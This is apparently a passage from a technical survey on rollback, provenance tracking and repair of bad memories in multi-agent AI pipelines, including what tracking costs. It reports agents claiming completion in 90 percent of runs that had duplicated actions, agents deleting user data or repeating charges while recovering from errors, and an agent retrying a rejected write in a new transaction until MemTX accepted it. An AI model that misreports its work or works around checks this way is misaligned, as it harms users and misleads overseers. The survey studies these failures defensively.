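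MemTX, the shared-memory system by Li and colleagues, chooses the repair according to the type of item. Suppose a lookup tool wrongly reports that order 841 qualifies for a refund. A support agent saves this as a belief, another agent adds it to the customer's profile, and a third pays the refund. When someone retracts the belief, MemTX follows its descendants and treats each type differently:

| Type of descendant | Repair | In the example |
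|---|---|---|
| Belief | Revoke it permanently | The belief that a refund is due |
| Summary, profile, index entry or shared copy | Quarantine it until someone rebuilds it from the remaining sources | The customer's profile |
| Reversible tool action | Record that it needs compensation | A status change on the order |
| Irreversible tool action | Record that its effect has escaped | The refund |

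A summary usually combines several sources, so it makes sense to rebuild it rather than discard it. But MemTX revokes every belief that descends from the bad one, even those that another source supports. This resembles Delete and Rederive without the rederivation step, so an agent has to establish a revoked belief from scratch.

Li and colleagues checked the repair rule by having software explore 5.5 million possible states of a small system with up to four records and three simultaneous transactions. An early check exposed a bug that left some descendants in use after an agent abandoned a transaction. After they fixed it, the software found no violations. The final check shows that the records end up in the right state, but not that anyone has carried out the compensation, which MemTX only logs as an obligation.

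MemTX also blocks irreversible tool calls while certain memory writes are awaiting approval, to prevent mistakes that can't be undone. In 24 simulated refund cases, it was the only one of nine systems that never paid a refund based on a wrong value, with all five models tested. But its protection applies to one transaction at a time. In a harder set of tests, MemTX correctly rejected an outdated write, and the agent then retried it in a new transaction. Because that transaction began after the correction, the write no longer counted as late, and MemTX accepted it with three of the five models.

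### A rule for what may survive a rollback

Restoring a system's files or servers doesn't help if the error remains in the agent's memory. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that manages cloud servers. A brief network fault leads the agent to believe that Database-3 has crashed. The agent shuts the database down and saves a second belief, that all traffic should go to Database-1. If an operator restores Database-3 but not the agent's memory, the agent reads in its memory that the database has crashed and shuts it down again.

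Their proposal, Epistemic State Replication, rolls back the servers and the beliefs together. It deactivates the bad premise *p* and everything derived from it. If a deactivated belief also had a sound source, a model tries to derive the belief again from its sound sources alone. Let *J*(*b*) be everything that belief *b* depends on, directly or through other beliefs. After the rollback, every active belief must satisfy one of two conditions:

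- *p* is not in *J*(*b*), so the belief never depended on the bad premise.
- The system has derived *b* again, and *p* is not in the new *J*(*b*).

He and Yu call this the rollback invariant. It is stricter than the support check in rollback repair, which can leave an item unchanged because one of its sources is sound. The invariant would require the shopping plan with the wrong budget to be derived again from the shoe size alone, and a model that kept to that source would then drop the $180.

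However, the published procedure can remove more than the invariant requires, because it makes one pass over the deactivated beliefs and never uses a newly repaired belief as a source for another. In the bus pipeline, suppose the northern inventory is wrong, but the press release also gives the total of 65. The procedure can derive the total again from the press release. The average per route depends on both the total and the number of routes, but the procedure would use only the number of routes, so the average would stay deactivated. Delete and Rederive would restore the total first and then use it to restore the average.

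The invariant also assumes that the recorded dependencies are complete and that the software that approves a repaired belief is right. There is little evidence of its practical value. In one recorded simulation, agents made 6.4 further mistakes per failure when He and Yu restored only the servers, and 0.15 when the beliefs were also repaired. He and Yu didn't preserve repeated trials or many of the settings.

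### What no rollback can undo

Some actions can't be reversed even when the record of them is perfect. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example from the bus pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading the northern inventory |
| Restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Editing a private draft with a saved copy |
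| Compensable | A further action at a known, limited cost | Ordering chargers that the city can return for a fixed fee |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Revoking the depot staff's access to a system |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for it | Sending the report to a newspaper |

An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if there is a complete record of that state, the agent has the authority to put it back without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the changed state. Deleting a message from a website, for example, isn't an exact undo if someone has already read it.

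Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change anything, they labeled 115 irreversible. The labels are drafts, and when one of the researchers reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft labels. Most of the other ratings put the tool in a class whose changes are harder to undo.

A rollback should be judged by what it preserves as well as what it removes, because even a successful restoration can erase someone else's later work. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and someone else later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy erased both changes in all four versions of the test. A method that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit, but when both edits affected the same line, it left the decision to a person. In a database test, an agent created a table and someone else added a row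 to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also destroyed the new row.

Compensation always has a cost. *Revisable by Design* (2026) argues that a better model or planner can't reduce the cost of compensating for an action once it has happened. Developers can reduce it only by changing the tools, for example by adding a way to cancel an order, or by postponing irreversible steps.

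*Cordon* makes local changes in a separate copy of the files and holds outgoing messages and other external actions in an outbox until it has checked the whole task. If the check fails, it discards the copy and cancels the actions. In five scripted failures, it rolled back the local changes in a median of about 4 milliseconds, and all 15 checks on resuming the work passed. Once Cordon has released an email, it can only record what happened and support an attempt to compensate for it. The outbox therefore helps if someone discovers the invented 25 buses before the report goes out, but not if they discover them a week later, when the report has already been sent.

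### The danger of repeating an action

Selective replay can charge a card or send an email twice, because it repeats tool calls. Wang, Yu and colleagues therefore assume that any tool with outside effects can be reset, safely repeated or compensated for.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied accidentally repeated actions in 25,930 runs with simulated services. In some runs, a request timed out but was still on its way. Leading models checked whether the action had taken effect, saw no sign that it had and sent the request again, so the action happened twice in 56 percent of those runs. Checking cannot prevent this unless the service guarantees a maximum delay, because a delayed request looks the same as a lost one until it arrives.

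A more reliable remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to a request so that the service carries it out only once. When every service accepted such keys, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28 to 4 percent. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it. In 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

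A key prevents the same order from going through twice, but it doesn't correct a wrong order. If the invented figure of 25 buses led an agent to order 25 chargers, the repaired plan may require a different number. The agent then has to cancel the old order and place a new one under a new key.

Agents can also do harm when they try to recover without a plan. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined recorded runs in which an agent's code failed after some of its actions had taken effect, and the agent then rewrote the code and continued. Of 143 such recoveries, 30 were harmful: 20 repeated an earlier effect, 4 deleted a user's data and 6 took a wrong new action, such as ordering the wrong product. The rate was 24.6 percent when weighted to represent the full set of runs. Most of these cases came from one simulated shopping application, and many involved older models.

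A check for repeated calls would miss the deletions and the wrong new actions. Compensation is also difficult, because the agent must know which of its actions took effect before it can reverse them.

### Dependencies that nobody recorded

To correct an outside effect, someone first has to connect it to the bad record. *Always-On Agents* recommends that every side effect carry a reference back to the records that justified it. If the northern inventory turned out to be wrong, a search could list the emails and orders that need correcting. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any kind of rollback.

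MemTX, rollback repair and Epistemic State Replication follow only recorded links, so they cannot trace a bad memory to a later step that has no recorded reference to it. None of them flags a later step just because the agent had already read the bad memory.

Treating everything after the fault as affected would close many of these gaps inside the pipeline, but would also mean repeating sound work. It would not reach copies outside the pipeline. If an official takes the total of 65 buses from the emailed report and enters it in next year's budget, no arrow in the pipeline's graph leads to that budget.

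## What tracking costs in time, storage and model calls

A rollback can follow only recorded links. Tracking those links adds four kinds of computing overhead: capturing records while agents work, storing them, including them in prompts, and using a model to infer which inputs mattered. These differ so widely that a single overhead figure means little.

### Capturing records during a run

Souza and colleagues gave no overhead figure for PROV-AGENT, but there are two tests of Flowcept, the recording software it is built on. *Towards Lightweight Data Integration using Multi-workflow Provenance and Data Observability* (2023) describes a stress test on a supercomputer, in which up to 1,679 parallel workers ran tasks that did nothing but sleep for 1 or 30 seconds. The largest overhead was 1.7 percent, with 100,000 one-second tasks on 1,679 workers, and it was near zero in the other comparisons.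 Sending records to the database in larger batches saves time, but the records arrive later, which matters if someone wants to stop a bad figure while the agents are still running.

That test involved no language models. In *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL*, Rosendo, Souza and colleagues (2026) used Flowcept for 40 days while agents helped biologists study how 360 plants responded to nickel. Flowcept recorded every agent decision, model exchange, piece of generated code and supercomputer job, and added under 1 percent to the end-to-end runtime. Rosendo and colleagues don't describe how they measured this. Some requests waited up to two hours for the supercomputer, and if the runtime includes such waits, almost any recording overhead would look small. An ordinary question about the plants took 3 to 10 seconds, so 1 percent of that is at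 most a tenth of a second.

The percentage overhead also depends on how long the tasks last. In cloud tests in *ProvLight* (2023), an older capture tool called ProvLake added 1.71 percent (about 9 milliseconds) to half-second tasks and 0.26 percent (about 13 milliseconds) to five-second tasks. A model call usually takes long enough that a delay of that size would go unnoticed.

MemLineage does more work per record because it signs every memory entry. Ouyang and Hou timed its operations on a single processor core, one at a time.

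| Operation | Median time |
|---|---|
| Write an entry | 0.21 ms |
| Verify an entry | 0.08 ms |
| Verify and label eight retrieved entries | 0.72 ms |
| Prove that an entry is in a log of 16 entries | 0.02 ms |
| Prove that an entry is in a log of 256 entries | 0.30 ms |

The last two rows suggest that proofs may become slow as the log grows. Ouyang and Hou write that the time for a proof grows with the logarithm of the log's size, which would mean a doubling between 16 and 256 entries, but it rose 18-fold. If it kept growing in proportion to the log's size, one proof from a log of a million entries would take more than a second. A better implementation could probably avoid this, but the sub-millisecond figures come from small logs.

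### Recording lineage now or computing it later

A database can work out lineage while a query runs or later, when somebody asks about the result. *Smoke* (Psallidas, 2018) records it during the query. An operation that joins two tables has to find the matching rows anyway, so it can record their positions as it works. Smoke stores these positions in a format designed for speed and can prepare for particular lineage questions if they are known in advance. Psallidas reports that this cut the recording overhead by orders of magnitude compared with earlier systems, and that lineage queries were fast enough for interactive charts, which need a response within about 150 milliseconds.

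*GProM*, by Arab, Feng and colleagues, describes the opposite approach, in which the system records no lineage when a query first runs. If a user later requests provenance, GProM translates the request into an ordinary query that also returns the contributing rows, and sends it to the database. This avoids any recording overhead, but each provenance request can be slow. In *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025), GProM's average overhead on a 100 MB database was 75 percent for one group of queries and 97 percent for another. On a 1 GB database, the averages were 191 and 577 percent. At those rates, a ten-second query would take about 29 or 68 seconds with provenance.

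ProvSQL rewrites queries as GProM does, but tracks provenance whenever the user has tracking switched on. Sen and colleagues found that queries took about two to three times as long overall with tracking on, and this ratio stayed almost constant on databases from 1 to 10 GB. One query, which computed eight totals and averages, ran out of memory on databases larger than 2 GB, on a computer with 64 GB of memory. Another ran as fast with provenance as without it at one database size, because tracking happened to lead PostgreSQL to choose a better query plan.

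The better choice depends on how often people ask. Suppose recording adds *r* times a query's normal running time, and computing provenance later takes *d* times that running time. If people ask about a share *q* of queries, computing it later is cheaper when

*q* < *r*/*d*.

For example, if recording doubles the running time (*r* = 1) and a later computation takes three times as long as the original query (*d* = 3), waiting takes less time overall unless people ask about more than a third of queries. If recording adds only 1 percent, the threshold falls to about one query in 300. Flowcept's overhead is on the order of 1 percent, which favors recording agents' steps as they happen.

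### Why a model's step is hard to reconstruct later

GProM can compute the provenance of past changes to a database. It turns the recorded history into a query and runs it on the old version of the data, a technique called reenactment. According to *Optimizing Provenance Computations* (2017), the query "is guaranteed to return the same result" as the original update. Reenactment requires a database that keeps its old versions.

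A repeated model call is not guaranteed to give the same answer. When Lin and colleagues repeatedly ran older models on fixed texts, the meaning of an answer changed in up to 3 percent of runs. If each call in a 20-call run independently had a 3 percent chance of changing, the whole run would repeat with probability 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54. This estimate is optimistic for an agent that searches the web, since the pages may have changed and the provider may have withdrawn the model.

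Reconstruction on demand can still answer the narrower question of which part of a saved input is enough to produce a saved answer. BLIP does this, and it allows for answers that don't repeat exactly. If two outputs have probabilities within 0.01 of each other, BLIP accepts a match with either one. Lin and colleagues needed this rule in fewer than 1 percent of cases.

BLIP can't recover an input that nobody saved. If the runtime didn't record that the southern inventory failed to open, rerunning the extractor a week later may not reveal the problem, because the file might open this time. Saving each call's inputs, output and model version takes few resources, so it makes sense to do that immediately and leave the resource-intensive search for what mattered until someone doubts a claim.

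### Storing the traces

*Scientific Workflows and Provenance* (2013) noted that provenance can take up more space than a workflow's inputs and outputs combined. Agents increase the storage needed because each request to a model normally repeats the conversation so far. If a session has 50 turns and each turn adds 1,000 tokens, it contains 50,000 tokens of distinct text. Saving every request in full would store 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,275,000 tokens, about 25 times as much.

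Zheng and Yang made an upper-end estimate of the storage needed to keep every token, uncompressed, in a hypothetical one-gigawatt data center with a million fully used H100 chips. They assumed that each chip writes 2,000 tokens a second and reads 50 tokens for every token it writes. That makes about 102 billion tokens a second, or roughly 35 petabytes a day at four bytes per token.

On data from the service that Zheng and Yang operate, a general-purpose compressor shrank the traces by a factor of 20, while PostgreSQL's built-in compression achieved less than a factor of 2. A 20-fold reduction would shrink the 35 petabytes to about 1.8.

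Saving only the new messages would take less space, but it fails when an agent edits its earlier context. How often this happens is unclear. Zheng and Yang report it in 80 percent of sessions, which is hard to reconcile with their sample, where 3,794 of 5,951 sessions (64 percent) never split into separate versions.

Organizing the records as they arrive also takes processing time. Zheng and Yang cite the database company ClickHouse, which replaced the part of its logging system that parsed and transformed incoming records. The new version handled 20 times as much data with less than a tenth of the processing power. Those were ordinary software logs, but an agent database would face a similar choice between working out the links when records arrive and working them out during each search.

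### Carrying provenance in prompts

Provenance takes up space in a model's context whenever agents pass it along with their claims. For example, if 1,000 claims pass through five agents and each agent reads each claim once, the agents make 5,000 reads in total, each of which includes the claim's provenance.

| Attached to each claim | Calculation | Added input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A 200-token record | 1,000 × 5 × 200 | 1,000,000 |
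| A 10-token identifier for a record stored elsewhere | 1,000 × 5 × 10 | 50,000 |

Lin and colleagues quote a GPT-4o mini price of $0.15 per million input tokens. At that price, the full records would cost 15 cents and the identifiers less than 1 cent. Having the agents copy the records into their output, as in Cao and Dou's experiment, would add 60 cents, because output tokens cost four times as much. The cost also rises with the number of calls, since an agent normally resends its context each time.

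Context space may be a bigger problem than money. If an agent received all 1,000 claims at once, their provenance would take up 200,000 tokens of its context, compared with 10,000 tokens for identifiers.

An identifier alone doesn't show a model that nobody has checked the figure of 25 buses, so the model may repeat the figure with full confidence. Jiao and colleagues found that a short verdict beside the claim can largely prevent this. An agent with only the identifier could look up the record, which would take a tool call and another 200 tokens. If agents did this for one claim in ten, the total would rise from 50,000 to 150,000 tokens, still far below a million. An identifier is also useless to an outsider who receives the report but can't access the stored records.

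MemLineage wraps each retrieved memory in a short tag with an eight-character identifier and a trust label, and keeps the signature, parents and weights outside the prompt. This gives the model each memory's trust level without putting the whole history in the prompt.

### Using a model to infer what mattered

MemLineage's write time of 0.21 milliseconds doesn't include a model call. If a second model judges how much each parent influenced a new entry, every write needs one extra call. That call may include up to 20 candidate parents of 2,000 characters each, or roughly 10,000 tokens. Ouyang and Hou put a typical model call at 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, so a judged write could take about 500 to 5,000 times as long as an unjudged one. Counting every item in the context as a full parent avoids the call but marks too many entries as tainted.

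BLIP makes many model calls for each answer. The table shows what BLIP added to the original question when Lin and colleagues ran it on GPT-4o mini with their recommended settings.

| Documents | Average length | Added cost, as a multiple of the original question | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 8,972 tokens | 1.3 | 8.0 s |
| Wikipedia (NL_DEV) | 7,957 tokens | 1.1 | 8.3 s |
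| Wikipedia (HotpotQA) | 1,233 tokens | 1.1 | 4.0 s |
| Legal contracts | 9,964 tokens | 1.4 | 9.8 s |
| Medical texts | 891 tokens | 1.2 | 4.2 s |

An answer with provenance costs 2.1 to 2.4 times as much as an answer alone. The times do not include preparing the numerical representations that BLIP uses to rank passages, which can be done in advance. On the scientific papers, the simpler method of removing one sentence at a time took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as asking the original question.

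Part of BLIP's saving comes from caching. Providers charge less for the beginning of a prompt if it matches an earlier one. BLIP removes sentences from the end first, so successive prompts share a long beginning. Users who can accept longer passages can also stop after the first phase. On the first three collections in the table, stopping there added 0.2 to 0.35 times the cost of the question and took about 2 seconds or less, but the passages made up 11 to 20 percent of the text instead of 3 to 8 percent.

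Suppose each of the 1,000 claims in the earlier illustration came from a 9,000-token document. Running BLIP on all of them, at 1.3 times the original compute, would take about as much compute as reading 11.7 million tokens, nearly 12 times as much as carrying full records through five agents. Running it on only 20 doubtful claims would take about as much as reading 234,000 tokens.

### Private data and the duty to delete it

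A detailed trace also copies whatever private information the agents read, so a more complete trace contains more data to protect. A model may read 35 pages to answer one question about the police records that Lin and colleagues describe, and a log of the full prompt would contain all 35.

Traces can also be used for more than auditing. Zheng and Yang list training new models among the main reasons to keep them, and Rosendo and colleagues plan to turn their provenance records into training data for biology models. Privacy would be a much greater concern for conversations with customers or patients than for plant measurements. Wang and colleagues list privacy-aware auditing as an open problem in the field.

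Repetition makes deletion harder. If a user mentions an illness in the first turn of a 50-turn session and the agent never shortens its context, the remark appears in all 50 saved requests. Storing each message once and having requests refer to it would leave only one copy to erase, though summaries could still repeat the remark.

A duty to delete also conflicts with the purpose of an audit log, which is to stop anyone from quietly removing entries. MemLineage's log eases the conflict because it stores a fingerprint computed from an entry's identifier and signature, not its text. An operator could erase the text and keep evidence that the entry had existed and that someone had deleted it, but an auditor could no longer check whether the entry had supported a claim. Linera's destruction of encryption keys has the same drawback, for both the entry and its descendants. Neither system's tests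 establish whether what remains would satisfy a legal duty to delete.

### Costs that nobody has measured at scale

The published measurements come from a laboratory campaign, benchmark databases of up to 10 GB, single questions and a single processor core. None covers a large commercial pipeline in which thousands of agents write to shared records at once. Nobody has reported how much time, how much storage or how many model calls such a pipeline would need to have a model judge every write, or to remove one person's data from years of traces.

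Search times are just as uncertain. Rosendo and colleagues report that answering a question about provenance took 3 to 10 seconds, but the example they show covers only 24 tasks. Finding everything derived from one bad record among millions of agent steps could take much longer. None of these overhead figures include the time people spend labeling sources, reviewing flagged claims and approving blocked actions.

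Rosendo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can answer a provenance question while the recording service is down. If the service fails during a run, the operator has to stop the agents or let them continue with a gap in the record. Even a few links missing from the record can later leave many affected items in use, as they did in the test of MemoRepair.
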